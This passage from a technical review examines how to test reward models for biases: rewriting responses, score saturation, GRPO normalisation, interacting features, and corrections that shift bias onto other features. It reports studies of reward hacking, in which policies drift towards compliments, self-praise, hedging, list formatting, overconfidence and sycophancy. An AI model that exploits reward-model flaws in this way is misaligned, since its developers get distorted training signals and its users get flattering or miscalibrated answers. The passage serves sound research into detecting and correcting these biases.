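Most of the correlations are weak, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B. They don't simply favor the style of the model they came from. Skywork-Qwen-8B derives from Qwen3-8B, yet its scores correlate less with that model's style (0.06) than with Llama-3.1-8B's (0.17).

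Fein and colleagues interpret this as contamination by style. But the evidence is correlational, and Qwen2.5-7B may assign relatively high probability to good answers for reasons largely unrelated to style. The correlations also pool responses to different prompts, whose scores have no common zero. Nobody has trained a policy to see whether it drifts towards the favoured style.

If the effect is real, comparing a policy's response with another model's rewrite measures the change of author as well as the change of feature. The size of this error is unknown for the most common rewriter, because the method needs token probabilities and Fein and colleagues couldn't obtain them for OpenAI's models. Reber and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They used GPT-4o to rewrite dialogue responses twice, so that each ended with its original sentiment. The distribution of scores still shifted, so GPT-4o's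 other changes had affected the reward.

RATE removes that shift by comparing two rewrites, so its estimate describes the feature's effect in GPT-4o's prose. With ξ again standing for the properties that rewriting disturbs, it is an average of

R(x, 1, Z, ξ) − R(x, 0, Z, ξ)

with ξ drawn from GPT-4o's rewrites. A forecast of training needs the same average with ξ drawn from the policy's responses. The two are equal if the reward is additive, as the RATE theorem assumes. If the reward model gives credit for a cheerful tone only in polished prose, RATE will find an effect that a policy with a rougher style can't benefit from.

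The original texts can be just as unlike what the policy writes. Reber and colleagues measured the effect of length on film reviews and on answers from ELI5, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. One answer begins "I came here from Digg when the collapse came". Such texts are fine for checking whether an estimator works, but they give little assurance that the measured effect of length applies to a chatbot's answers. The study's dialogue and HelpSteer data are closer to what a policy writes.

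### Text that a polite rewriter never produces

The errors described so far mostly make a feature look more important than it is. A rewriter can also hide a problem by correcting flaws that a policy would produce. GPT-4o would probably correct the repeated text and sudden switches of language that a badly constrained policy can produce, just as it corrects typos, so a sensitivity measured on its rewrites doesn't show how the reward model scores such text.

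Pathmanathan and Huang used reward-guided decoding to find a misspelled harmful answer that received a high score. A test that asked GPT-4o to make answers more harmful would probably have produced correctly spelled answers and missed this failure. However, the failure was found by deliberate search, not through training, so the case for this second kind of error rests more on reasoning than on measurement. A direct test would compare the range of text that a rewriter produces with the text that a policy writes late in training.

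### Editing the policy's own text

The simplest improvement is to start from the policy's own responses. This requires only some sampling, which the researcher has to repeat as the policy changes. Where possible, she should delete the feature from responses that have it, so that at least one text in each pair is something the policy wrote. Deletion by script also keeps the policy's style, though it can leave a gap in the argument or a sentence that refers to deleted text. Adding a feature to responses that lack it is riskier, because it may be missing from those responses because it doesn't fit them.

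The policy can also rewrite its own responses, which avoids importing another model's style. Fein and colleagues did this to test for length bias. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve school mathematics problems and then rewrite its correct solutions to be much more verbose. They measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above an incorrect one, before and after the rewrite. In a separate experiment, they drew 64 ordinary answers to each problem from a smaller Llama model and calculated the correlation between length and reward for each problem.

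| Reward model | Correct answer wins, original | Correct answer wins, verbose rewrite | Length–reward correlation, ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.297 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −0.024 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −0.005 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.030 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.022 |

DeBERTa, an older reward model, gives longer answers higher scores in both experiments. The four newer models seem to penalise length heavily in the rewrites, but their scores for ordinary answers are almost unrelated to length. One likely reason is that the rewrites were much longer than usual, averaging 477 words compared with 171 for the original solutions. Another is that longer ordinary answers may have other merits that offset a penalty. The experiments can't separate these explanations, partly because they used different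 Llama models. A developer who relied on the rewrites would expect best-of-n to favour short answers, but the ordinary answers provide little evidence that it would.

Using the policy itself to rewrite responses avoids introducing another model's style, but the editing instruction can still make it produce text it wouldn't otherwise write. A policy told to be verbose has a different output distribution from the same policy answering the original prompt. Small policies are also poor editors and may damage the content while changing the target feature.

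### Checking the likelihood of an edit

A researcher with access to the policy's token probabilities can check whether an edit has produced text the policy would be very unlikely to write. This takes one pass through the policy for each text, which uses much less compute than generating new responses. The check should cover the edited words and those just after them, because an average over the whole response can hide a very unlikely token. Suppose a 300-token answer has an average log-probability of −0.69 per token, and the researcher inserts a ten-token sentence. If the first inserted token has a probability of one in a million and the others each have a probability of one half, the average falls only to −0.74.

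The inserted words may have a low likelihood only because the policy would have phrased the feature differently. To estimate the probability of the feature itself, the researcher can cut each edited response at the point of the edit, sample a hundred continuations from the policy, and count how many have the feature. If none do, the true rate at that point could still be as high as about 3%. This method only works for features with a definite place in the text.

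High likelihood isn't sufficient either, since bland or repetitive text can be very predictable. The relative measure from Fein and colleagues can show whether a rewrite has become less typical of the policy and more typical of other models, in which case the rewriter has probably changed the style. This measure requires token probabilities from several other language models. None of these checks can reveal strange text that the rewriter didn't produce.

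### Pairs that the policy wrote itself

The researcher can also avoid edits by sampling many responses to the same prompt from the policy and picking pairs that match in content but differ in the feature. Because the policy wrote both texts, neither a rewriter's style nor an impossible combination can affect the result. To build a correction for length bias on open-ended prompts, Fein and colleagues compared the two longest with the two shortest of 64 responses to each prompt. They didn't match the responses for content, so the longer ones may have differed in other ways too.

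Matching reduces that problem, but it requires judging whether two responses have the same content, and any overlooked difference reintroduces selection effects. It also needs many samples, because if a feature appears in one response in a thousand, only about 6% of prompts will yield an example among 64 responses. If the policy never writes matching responses both with and without the feature, there are no pairs to compare, but the researcher at least learns that she can't answer her question from the policy's own text.

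Natural pairs also change what the test measures. Hooker and Mentch prove that, in a linear model, an input's importance shrinks to the share of its variance that remains once the other inputs are fixed. For two normally distributed inputs with a correlation of 0.9, that share is about a fifth. This reduction is appropriate for forecasting this policy's next steps, and it corresponds to the p_c(1 − p_c) weight in the covariance. But a developer auditing a reward model for use with other people's policies may still want to know about a large bonus for a combination that this policy never writes.

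## Saturating scores, rescaling and the size of the training signal

Even when an edit produces text the policy might well write, the change in score may be a poor measure of the policy's incentive to write it. Many developers transform a reward model's scores before training on them, and the training algorithm may then rescale them. One common transformation is the Bradley–Terry model's sigmoid function σ, which maps every score to a value between 0 and 1.

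Suppose adding a compliment to the user always raises the raw score by 2. If the response starts at a raw score of 0, the squashed reward rises from 0.50 to 0.88, a gain of 0.38. If it starts at 5, the reward rises from 0.993 to 0.999, a gain of 0.006. The squashed reward is saturated there, so the same edit has less than a sixtieth of the effect.

A researcher who measures squashed rewards on responses that are already good will therefore find almost no preference for compliments, and she will miss the large incentive that a policy writing poor responses has to add them. If she measures raw scores instead, she will report a gain of 2 everywhere, which overstates the incentive when training uses the squashed reward, because a raw gain of 2 raises the squashed reward by at most 0.46.

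Judges that give whole marks up to a maximum saturate too. Suppose the compliment adds two marks out of ten. A response with 5 marks rises to 7, one with 9 rises to 10, and one with 10 stays at 10. If 60% of the test responses already have 10 marks, 20% have 9 and the rest have 8 or fewer, the average gain is 0.6. A weaker policy whose answers usually get 5 would gain the full two marks.

Rounding can also make small preferences harder to detect. If the unrounded scores are evenly spread, a preference worth 0.3 of a mark raises about three in ten marks by a whole mark and leaves the rest unchanged. The average change over many pairs is still about 0.3, but the median is zero. If the judge's token probabilities are available, the researcher can detect small preferences by averaging the possible marks, weighted by their probabilities. To forecast training, she still needs the rounded marks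 if the policy will receive those.

### Rewards that flatten on purpose

The zero of a Bradley–Terry scale is arbitrary for each prompt, so a developer who wants to squash the scores must first choose a reference point. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference response's score. They want training to multiply each response's original probability by its probability of being good, raised to the power 1/β. The KL-regularised optimum multiplies it by exp(reward/β), so the reward must be

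u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

u rises almost point for point with r well below the reference score and flattens towards zero above it. The table shows what a raw gain of 2 becomes under each transformation.

| Raw score before the edit, relative to the reference | Gain in σ | Gain in log σ |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.04 | 1.96 |
| −2 | 0.38 | 1.43 |
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

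The sigmoid and log-sigmoid transformations behave similarly on good responses but very differently on bad ones. The sigmoid is flat at both ends, so improving a terrible answer raises the reward only slightly. With the log-sigmoid, the same improvement raises it by nearly the full raw gain.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compare a response that would beat the reference 99% of the time with one that would beat it 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on raw rewards multiplies the probability of the second response relative to the first by about 10, while training on the transformed reward multiplies it by only 1.01. They doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell the two responses apart, so a tenfold shift would mostly reflect noise.

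The transformation also changes how two rewards combine. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has 99% and 45%. Their raw scores have the same total, but the transformed total favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8. An edit that gains on one reward and loses on the other may therefore leave the raw total unchanged but still change what the policy learns.

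Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO. For helpfulness, they set the reference at the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores on each prompt. The transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw reward at every level of KL divergence. It also led to fewer answers that were formatted as lists or told the user to consult a professional, two shortcuts that the raw reward encouraged. Both training runs used the same reward model, so a test of its raw scores would have given the same result for both, even though their outcomes differed.

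Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later applied the plain sigmoid in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. Their reward is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of a response from the reference policy. The policy starts out writing similar responses, so most early differences are near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. The reward then flattens as the policy improves, which is when they expect reward hacking.

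Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and had a language model compare its answers with those of the starting model, adjusting for length. The policy trained on raw rewards won 0.1% of the comparisons, the one trained on the sigmoid of the rewards won 70.8%, and the one trained on the log-sigmoid won 47.6%. Rescaling the scores linearly, using the lowest and highest seen so far, creates no flat region but still achieved a 67.0% win rate. Much of the sigmoid's benefit may therefore have come from making the rewards smaller relative to the KL penalty. Increasing the KL coefficient tenfold also improved the win rate with raw rewards.

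The sigmoid helped less under GRPO than under PPO. Fu and colleagues think this is because very large rewards destabilise PPO's critic, the network trained to predict rewards, and GRPO has no critic. GRPO's own rescaling of rewards may be another reason.

### How group normalisation can undo saturation

A response's advantage is its score after GRPO has adjusted it for the group's mean and standard deviation. Take a group of eight in which one response contains the compliment and scores δ more than the other seven, which tie. The mean is δ/8 above the tied scores, so the response with the compliment is 7δ/8 above the mean. The population standard deviation is √7 · δ/8, and the advantage is

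(7δ/8) / (√7 · δ/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65

The other seven responses each get about −0.38. The gap δ cancels out, so the saturated gain of 0.006 produces the same advantage as the gain of 0.38. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives 2.47 and −0.35 for the same case because it uses the sample standard deviation. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, the advantages depend only on the sign of the difference between the rewards.

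Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. A constant of 0.0001 lowers the advantage for a gap of 0.006 only from 2.65 to 2.52, but the effect is large when saturation is extreme. If the compliment raises a raw score from 12 to 14, the squashed gap is about five millionths, and the constant lowers the advantage to 0.05.

Responses in a real group usually differ in other ways too. If those differences have a standard deviation of s and are unrelated to the compliment, its average advantage is roughly

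(7δ/8) / √(s² + 7δ²/64)

For a gap of 0.5, the advantage is 2.26 when s is 0.1 and 0.43 when s is 1, so it depends on how large the gap is compared with the rest of the variation in the group.

Whether saturation still matters then depends on where the other responses score. If all eight have raw scores near 5, the sigmoid compresses their other differences about as much as the compliment's effect, and dividing by the standard deviation largely restores both. In a group with both good and poor responses, saturation still makes the compliment's effect much smaller for the good ones. Suppose four responses have a raw score of 5 and four have a raw score of 0, so that without compliments their advantages are 1 and −1. Adding the compliment to one good response raises its advantage from 1.00 to 1.02, while adding it to one poor response raises its advantage from −1.00 to 0.38.

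Dr. GRPO, a variant described in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the group with seven ties, the compliment's advantage is then 0.33 for an unsaturated response and 0.005 for a saturated one, so the size of the squashed gain matters again.

The choice matters most when the scores in a group are close together, since noise may then account for most of the differences. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved results with dense, noisy rewards and made little difference with sparse, noise-free ones. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, with the division, a lower bound on the error of the estimated update is inversely proportional to the variance of a prompt's rewards.

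Wang, Hao and colleagues added a bonus of 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0 to the reward whenever a response had a certain feature, and trained with GRPO. A larger bonus made the policy start exploiting the feature sooner. When the bonus rewarded a particular format, however, the format's prevalence took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. They attribute this to the policy's difficulty in producing the format. Normalisation may also contribute, because once a bonus accounts for most of the variation in reward within a group, enlarging it barely changes the advantages.

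### What win rates and standardised effects leave out

For algorithms that don't normalise, the scale of the reward matters as much as the KL coefficient. Multiplying every reward by c changes the objective to

c · E[r] − β · KL = c · (E[r] − (β/c) · KL)

The factor c outside the brackets doesn't affect which policy is best, so the result is the same as keeping the original reward and dividing β by c.

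Suppose reward model B gives exactly four times the score of reward model A. Self-praise adds 0.5 points under A and 2 under B, and the policy's scores on each prompt have a standard deviation of 1 under A and 4 under B. The version with self-praise wins equally often under both, and the standardised effect (the average gain divided by the standard deviation) is 0.5 for both. But if 5% of responses contain self-praise before training, independently of their other qualities, the optimal policy at β = 0.5 uses it in 12.5% of responses under A and 74% under B.

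Reporting only a win rate or a standardised effect leaves out the factor of four. Correcting a reward model for bias can also change the scale of its scores, so comparing win rates before and after the correction may miss a change in the strength of optimisation.

GRPO normally divides by the standard deviation of scores within one prompt. When it does, a standardised effect is close to what the researcher needs, as long as she divides by the same standard deviation. A standard deviation over a whole test set also includes differences between prompts. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1 within prompts and 3 between them, the standard deviation over the whole set is 3.16, and a gain of 0.5 appears as 0.16 standard deviations instead of 0.5.

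β still matters when rewards are normalised. If the rewards on a prompt have a standard deviation of s, dividing them by s initially has the same effect as keeping the raw rewards and multiplying β by s. Prompts with closely spaced scores therefore get a weaker effective KL penalty than prompts with widely spaced ones.

### The spread of the policy's rewards

The same spread limits how quickly a policy can learn from unnormalised rewards. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* measures it as reward variance, which is the variance of a reward model's scores for one policy's responses to one prompt. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the average variance raised to the power −1/3. If the average variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower bound is ten times larger. Multiplying all rewards by c multiplies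 the variance by c², so comparing variances between reward models requires a common reward scale.

Ranking responses correctly doesn't prevent the slowdown. In one experiment, ArmoRM, an open reward model, stood in for the true reward. Compressing its scores without changing any ranking gave a perfectly accurate reward model with a variance of 0.11. Five ordinary reward models had variances between 0.31 and 0.63 and ranked only 59–66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly. A 2.8-billion-parameter policy improved more slowly in true reward under the perfectly accurate model than under less accurate ones. Across the reward models tested, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses.

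These runs were short and used RLOO, an algorithm that subtracts a baseline from each reward without dividing by the group's standard deviation. With long enough training, the gains in true reward from the less accurate models levelled off sooner and could reverse because of reward hacking.

Reward variance also limits the initial pressure towards any single feature. A covariance can't exceed the product of two standard deviations, so for a feature with base rate p,

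|Cov(g, r)| ≤ √(p(1 − p)) · (standard deviation of r)

If a feature appears in 20% of samples and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the covariance between feature and score is at most 0.04. At β = 0.5, the small-pressure formula then gives a change of at most eight percentage points in the feature's rate. A researcher can calculate this limit from samples and scores before editing anything, but it may not hold under strong optimisation.

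### Differences between equally good responses

A larger reward variance speeds up learning, but the policy may learn the wrong thing. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discretizing Reward Models* that variance helps when it separates better responses from worse ones, but does harm when the reward model is "oversensitive", meaning that it gives different scores to equally good responses.

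One prompt asks for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Skywork V1, an open reward model, gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, scored −18.8. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), two correct answers with the same meaning, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", scored a quarter of a point apart. If seven responses in a group of eight used the lower-scoring phrase and one used the higher-scoring phrase, with nothing else to distinguish them, GRPO would give the higher-scoring response an advantage of 2.65, despite the small gap in raw scores.

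Viswanathan and colleagues count two scores as tied if they differ by less than a set tolerance. They define discriminative ability as the probability that the better of two unequal responses scores higher by more than the tolerance, and specificity as the probability that two equally good responses tie. On a part of RewardBench 2 where prompts can have several correct answers, four popular reward models had discriminative ability of 93–99% but specificity of 35–45%. The test treats all wrong answers to a prompt as equally bad, which may make specificity look somewhat worse than it is.

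Their remedy is to turn scores into coarse levels. They score each response four times while randomly switching off 2% of the reward model's internal units, to roughly estimate its uncertainty. They then group responses whose scores are probably close together and replace each score with the rank of its group. A small bonus for self-praise would usually disappear, but it could still push a response into a higher group and raise its score by a full level.

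A test of this used reward models trained mostly on pairs that differed in correctness, with 10% or 20% of pairs favouring hedging words such as "possibly". With 20%, the policy trained on the raw scores hedged more and more and followed instructions less accurately. One answer to a riddle began "I am a casino possibly a nightclub but likely a casino". The policy trained on coarse levels hedged less and kept its accuracy.

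With published reward models and GRPO, the coarse levels beat the raw scores by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and never lost by that much. Two comparisons weaken this result. In one, on mathematics problems, the average fell from 51.6 to 33.4 with coarse levels because one run failed, but this didn't count as a loss because the failed run also raised the standard deviation to 28.3. In the other, coarse levels raised the score from 39.5 to 45.9, still below the policy's score of 47.2 before training. All the training runs used the same base model.

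### What to report from an edit-based test

A researcher can make her result useful for different kinds of training by reporting the raw effect, the effect on the reward used in training, and the spread of that reward among the policy's responses to each prompt. She should report these separately for responses with low, middling and high original scores. The table gives an example in which self-praise always adds 0.5 to the raw score and training uses the sigmoid of that score. On each prompt, half of the policy's raw scores are one point above the figure in the first column and half are one point below it.

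| Raw score before the edit | Raw effect | Effect on squashed reward | Standard deviation of squashed rewards | Effect divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.111 | 0.57 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.122 | 0.231 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.043 | 0.111 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.34 |

For PPO or Dr. GRPO, the third column matters, together with β, and its values vary by a factor of 47. For GRPO with the usual division, the last column is a better guide, and its values vary by less than a factor of two. For best-of-n, none of these columns is enough, because the result depends on how often the edit moves a response to the top of its group.

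Researchers should measure the spread using at least as many samples per prompt as training will use. They should also report how often nearly all the responses to a prompt tie, because an average over prompts can hide these cases, and under GRPO even a tiny preference can produce a large advantage in them.

She should also publish the scores of each pair before and after the edit. Another developer may use a different transformation, and the average raw gain isn't enough to work out how much the edit would raise the transformed reward. If half the responses start at 0 and half at 5, a raw gain of 2 raises the sigmoid-squashed reward by 0.19 on average. Applying the sigmoid to the average scores, 2.5 before the edit and 4.5 after it, gives a rise of only 0.06.

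## Features that interact or move together

Two features interact when the effect of one on the reward depends on whether the other is present. Adding their separate effects then gives the wrong total. For example, if a citation raises the score by 0.4 and technical vocabulary raises it by 0.3, a response with both will gain more or less than 0.7. Even a correct sum can be a poor guide to training if the policy tends to use the features together and can't easily learn one without the other. Researchers need different measurements to find interaction and correlation, because interaction is a property of the reward model and correlation is a property of the policy.

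### A reward for the pair

Suppose a reward model deducts one point from an answer that has a citation but no technical vocabulary, and one point from an answer that has technical vocabulary but no citation. An answer with both reads like expert writing and scores three points more than an answer with neither. The two features appear independently, each in 20% of the policy's responses, so 64% have neither, 32% have exactly one and 4% have both.

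The researcher tests citations by adding or removing one and leaving everything else unchanged. In the 80% of responses without technical vocabulary, a citation lowers the score by 1. In the other 20% it raises the score from −1 to 3, a gain of 4. The average effect is

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 4 = 0

The same calculation gives zero for technical vocabulary, so she would conclude that neither feature matters.

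The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β). At β = 1, responses with neither feature have a total weight of 0.64, those with exactly one have 0.32 × 0.368 = 0.118, and those with both have 0.04 × 20.1 = 0.803. The weights add up to 1.561, so responses with both features make up 51% of the total. The table covers other values of β.

| | Neither | Exactly one | Both | Any citation |
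|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64% | 32% | 4% | 20% |
| β = 10 | 65% | 29% | 5.5% | 20.2% |
| β = 2 | 63% | 19% | 18% | 27% |
| β = 1 | 41% | 8% | 51% | 55% |
| β = 0.5 | 4% | 0.3% | 96% | 96% |

Comparing the policy's own responses doesn't help if the researcher looks at one feature at a time. Responses with and without a citation both average −0.2, so the reward gap is zero. The small-pressure formula then predicts no change in citations, which is nearly right at β = 10 and badly wrong at β = 1. She would find the incentive by treating the pair as a single feature, with a base rate of 4% and a reward gap of 3.33. At β = 10, the formula predicts that the pair's frequency will rise by 1.3 percentage points, close to the true 1.5.

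The average edit effect also depends on the test set. The reward in this example is −A − B + 5AB, where A is 1 if the response has a citation, B is 1 if it has technical vocabulary, and each is otherwise 0. The average effect of adding a citation is −1 + 5q, where q is the share of test responses with technical vocabulary. That average is −0.5 if 10% of the responses are technical and +1.5 if 50% are. A better editing method wouldn't remove this ambiguity. Reber and colleagues assume additivity only between the feature and whatever the rewriter disturbs, so RATE could correctly return an average of zero for this reward.

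The 51% figure assumes that the policy can learn how often to use the two features together. If a policy can only adjust the two rates separately, its expected reward, ignoring the KL penalty, is −p − q + 5pq, where p is the rate of citations and q is the rate of technical vocabulary. The gradient is zero when both rates are exactly 20%. If chance moves both slightly above 20%, training pushes them up, and if it moves both slightly below, training pushes them down. A language model can do better because it can use technical vocabulary more often after it has cited something. But early in training, chance may still affect whether such a pair of features becomes more or less common.

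### Features that the policy uses together

Training can make a feature more common even if the feature has no effect on the reward, because it may be correlated with one that does. Suppose a reward model adds one point for a closing summary and nothing for headings. Before training, 15% of the policy's responses have both, 5% have only headings, 5% have only a summary and 75% have neither. Removing the headings never changes the score, but at β = 1 the optimal policy uses headings in 34% of responses, up from 20%. This happens because training makes responses with summaries more likely, and most of those have headings.

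For features that come in degrees, a simple formula describes the same effect. Suppose the features of the reference policy's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution, and the reward is a weighted sum of the features with weights c₁, c₂ and so on. Under the optimal policy, the average of feature j changes by

(1/β) · Σ_k Cov(φ_j, φ_k) · c_k

A perfect edit would measure the weights, and the covariances come from the policy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues combined the two this way in their edit-based forecast. The formula works only if the reward is additive and the list of features that affect it is complete.

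Correcting a reward model for one bias can also change the policy's other features. Removing feature 1 from the reward sets c₁ to zero, which changes the average of every other feature φ_j by −Cov(φ_j, φ₁) · c₁/β compared with training on the uncorrected reward. If the policy's shorter answers tend to be more confident, removing the reward for length will also make the policy more confident. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution* and study when a test of the corrected reward model can detect it.

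### Reliance depends on the test set

Many published corrections estimate how much the reward depends on a feature and subtract that amount. To describe them in general terms, Lamparth and colleagues define the linear reliance of a reward r on a list of features Φ as

g = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ · E[Φ r]

where both averages are over the audit distribution. The entries of g are the weights in the best linear approximation to the reward on those test responses. A correction for feature i replaces r with r − g_i φ_i. On the same test responses, the new reliance on feature i is exactly zero and the reliance on every other listed feature stays the same. Repeating the audit will therefore show a clean success, whatever the policy goes on to do.

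If the reward is exactly a weighted sum of the listed features, g is the same on every test set. Interactions and curved effects make g vary between test sets. In one simulation, Lamparth and colleagues use a reward that contains both a feature and its square. The reliance on that feature is 1.0 when the feature averages zero in the test set and −1.4 when it averages −1.5. They use each estimate to correct the same reward model and optimise from the same reference policy. The first correction lowers the true reward by 0.10 and the second raises it by 0.14, so whether the correction helps depends on the test responses.

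### One audit and four outcomes

The theorem about four reference policies uses a small construction with three features, such as length, expressed confidence and true quality. The reward model adds up all three, but only quality matters. On the audit distribution the features are independent, so the correction for length leaves a reward equal to confidence plus quality. The four reference policies differ only in how strongly length is correlated with the other two features. The table shows how much the correction changes the optimised policy at β = 1. Under the third policy, the correlation between length and quality can be any small positive number, and is 0.1 here.

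| Length's correlation with confidence | Length's correlation with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success, but another bias moves |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Adding more test responses or more features to the audit doesn't help, because the reward model, the correction and the audit distribution are the same in all four cases. For the same reason, an edit-based test would give identical results for all four policies unless the researcher took the responses from each policy.

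Lamparth and colleagues use "bias substitution" for any change in an untargeted irrelevant feature, including a decrease. In the two rows where confidence changes, it falls. Reversing the sign of the correlation between confidence and length would make confidence rise without altering the audit, so the theorem also holds for that more worrying case.

The result depends on the audit distribution differing from the reference policy. If the researcher audits samples from the reference policy and knows β, she can weight each sample by exp(r/β) and estimate the outcome from the weighted averages. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the estimate becomes unreliable when the optimised policy often produces responses that the reference policy rarely produces. The theorem is therefore a strong objection to judging a correction by a fixed benchmark, but a much weaker objection to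 comparing the policy's own responses.

A companion theorem states what evidence is enough to identify the outcome of a correction. The researcher optimises one policy against the original reward and another against the corrected one, then compares their average true reward and their average level of each irrelevant feature that the correction didn't target. These differences always identify the right outcome because Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes by them. In practice, the theorem is useful as a list of what to report, but the researcher still has to find a stand-in for true reward and decide which features are irrelevant.

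### A length penalty in training

The GRPO experiment with a length penalty follows that prescription. Lamparth and colleagues trained policies against a Skywork reward model, then asked each policy to answer 1,000 trivia questions and state the probability that each answer was correct. The table gives penalties in reward points per 100 tokens. "Confidence separates right from wrong" is the chance that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than an incorrect one, with ties counted as half.

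| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Confidence separates right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

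Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 percentage points without the penalty and by 43 with the larger penalty. Most of that increase came from accuracy, which fell by 15 points, while confidence rose by only 4. The four training runs with the larger penalty varied a good deal, and the 95% interval for their accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52. The changes with the smaller penalty were in the same direction but mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

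Lamparth and colleagues suggest that hedging takes extra words and that reward models tend to score hedged answers lower, so a length penalty further rewards the policy for dropping its hedges. This is plausible, but they didn't test whether this reward model gives higher scores to confident answers from the trained policies. They also didn't count refusals, which could lower measured accuracy too, though they consider this unlikely. The experiment is good evidence that penalising length harmed something else, but weaker evidence that the optimisation pressure moved to confidence in particular.

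The sycophancy results show that a feature's correlation with length doesn't guarantee that a length penalty will change it. In a separate study, Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. Yet the trained policies abandoned correct answers about as often with the length penalty as without it, although the penalty might be expected to favour sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues think the high starting rate left little room for an increase, but a rate of 65% can still rise considerably. The two studies also measured different behaviours, since the policies were tested on whether they gave in to a challenge about a fact, not on whether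 they took someone's side in a dispute.

Edits can help a developer choose which other features to watch. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit of the same reward model by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, who rewrote responses without changing their length. For 10 of the 17 attributes they tested, the reward model scored the version with the attribute higher, while a language model judge rated the version without it better. The ten included triple spaces between words and invented supporting details. A developer who penalises length could check whether the policy starts to use any of these. But the audit didn't test expressed confidence, so a developer who relied only on the audit would have missed the change in confidence in this experiment.

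The evidence from training is narrow because it comes from one policy with three billion parameters, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and a single language model graded the trivia answers. The conclusion also depends on the chosen features, since optimization pressure could have moved to politeness or formatting without anyone noticing. Both the definitions and the experiment mainly compare averages. If a policy's confidence rose from 0.8 to 1.0 on half its prompts and fell to 0.6 on the other half, its average would stay the same.

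### Published corrections under best-of-n

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published corrections for length bias by using the corrected reward models for best-of-n. The first, by Zeyu Huang and colleagues, fits a smooth curve of reward against length across all responses and subtracts it. The second, which Fein and colleagues built from the longest and shortest responses to each prompt, removes a direction from the reward model's internal state.

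On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended prompts, subtracting the curve reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward across all prompts together from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n chooses among responses to one prompt, so the correlation within each prompt is the one that matters. The table shows that correlation before and after each correction, and how often a judge that adjusts for length preferred the corrected model's choices to the original model's.

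| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, original | After subtracting the curve | After removing the direction | Win rate, curve | Win rate, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
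| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Subtracting the curve strengthened the within-prompt correlation for three of the five reward models and made the choices of two of them slightly worse. On school mathematics problems, it also lowered the accuracy of AllenAI-Llama-8B's choices from 71.5% to 67.9%. Removing the direction brought every within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval closer to zero and improved the choices of four reward models. But a correction can evidently reduce the correlation and still lead to worse responses. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, removing the direction nearly eliminated the correlation but produced the worst win rate in the table.

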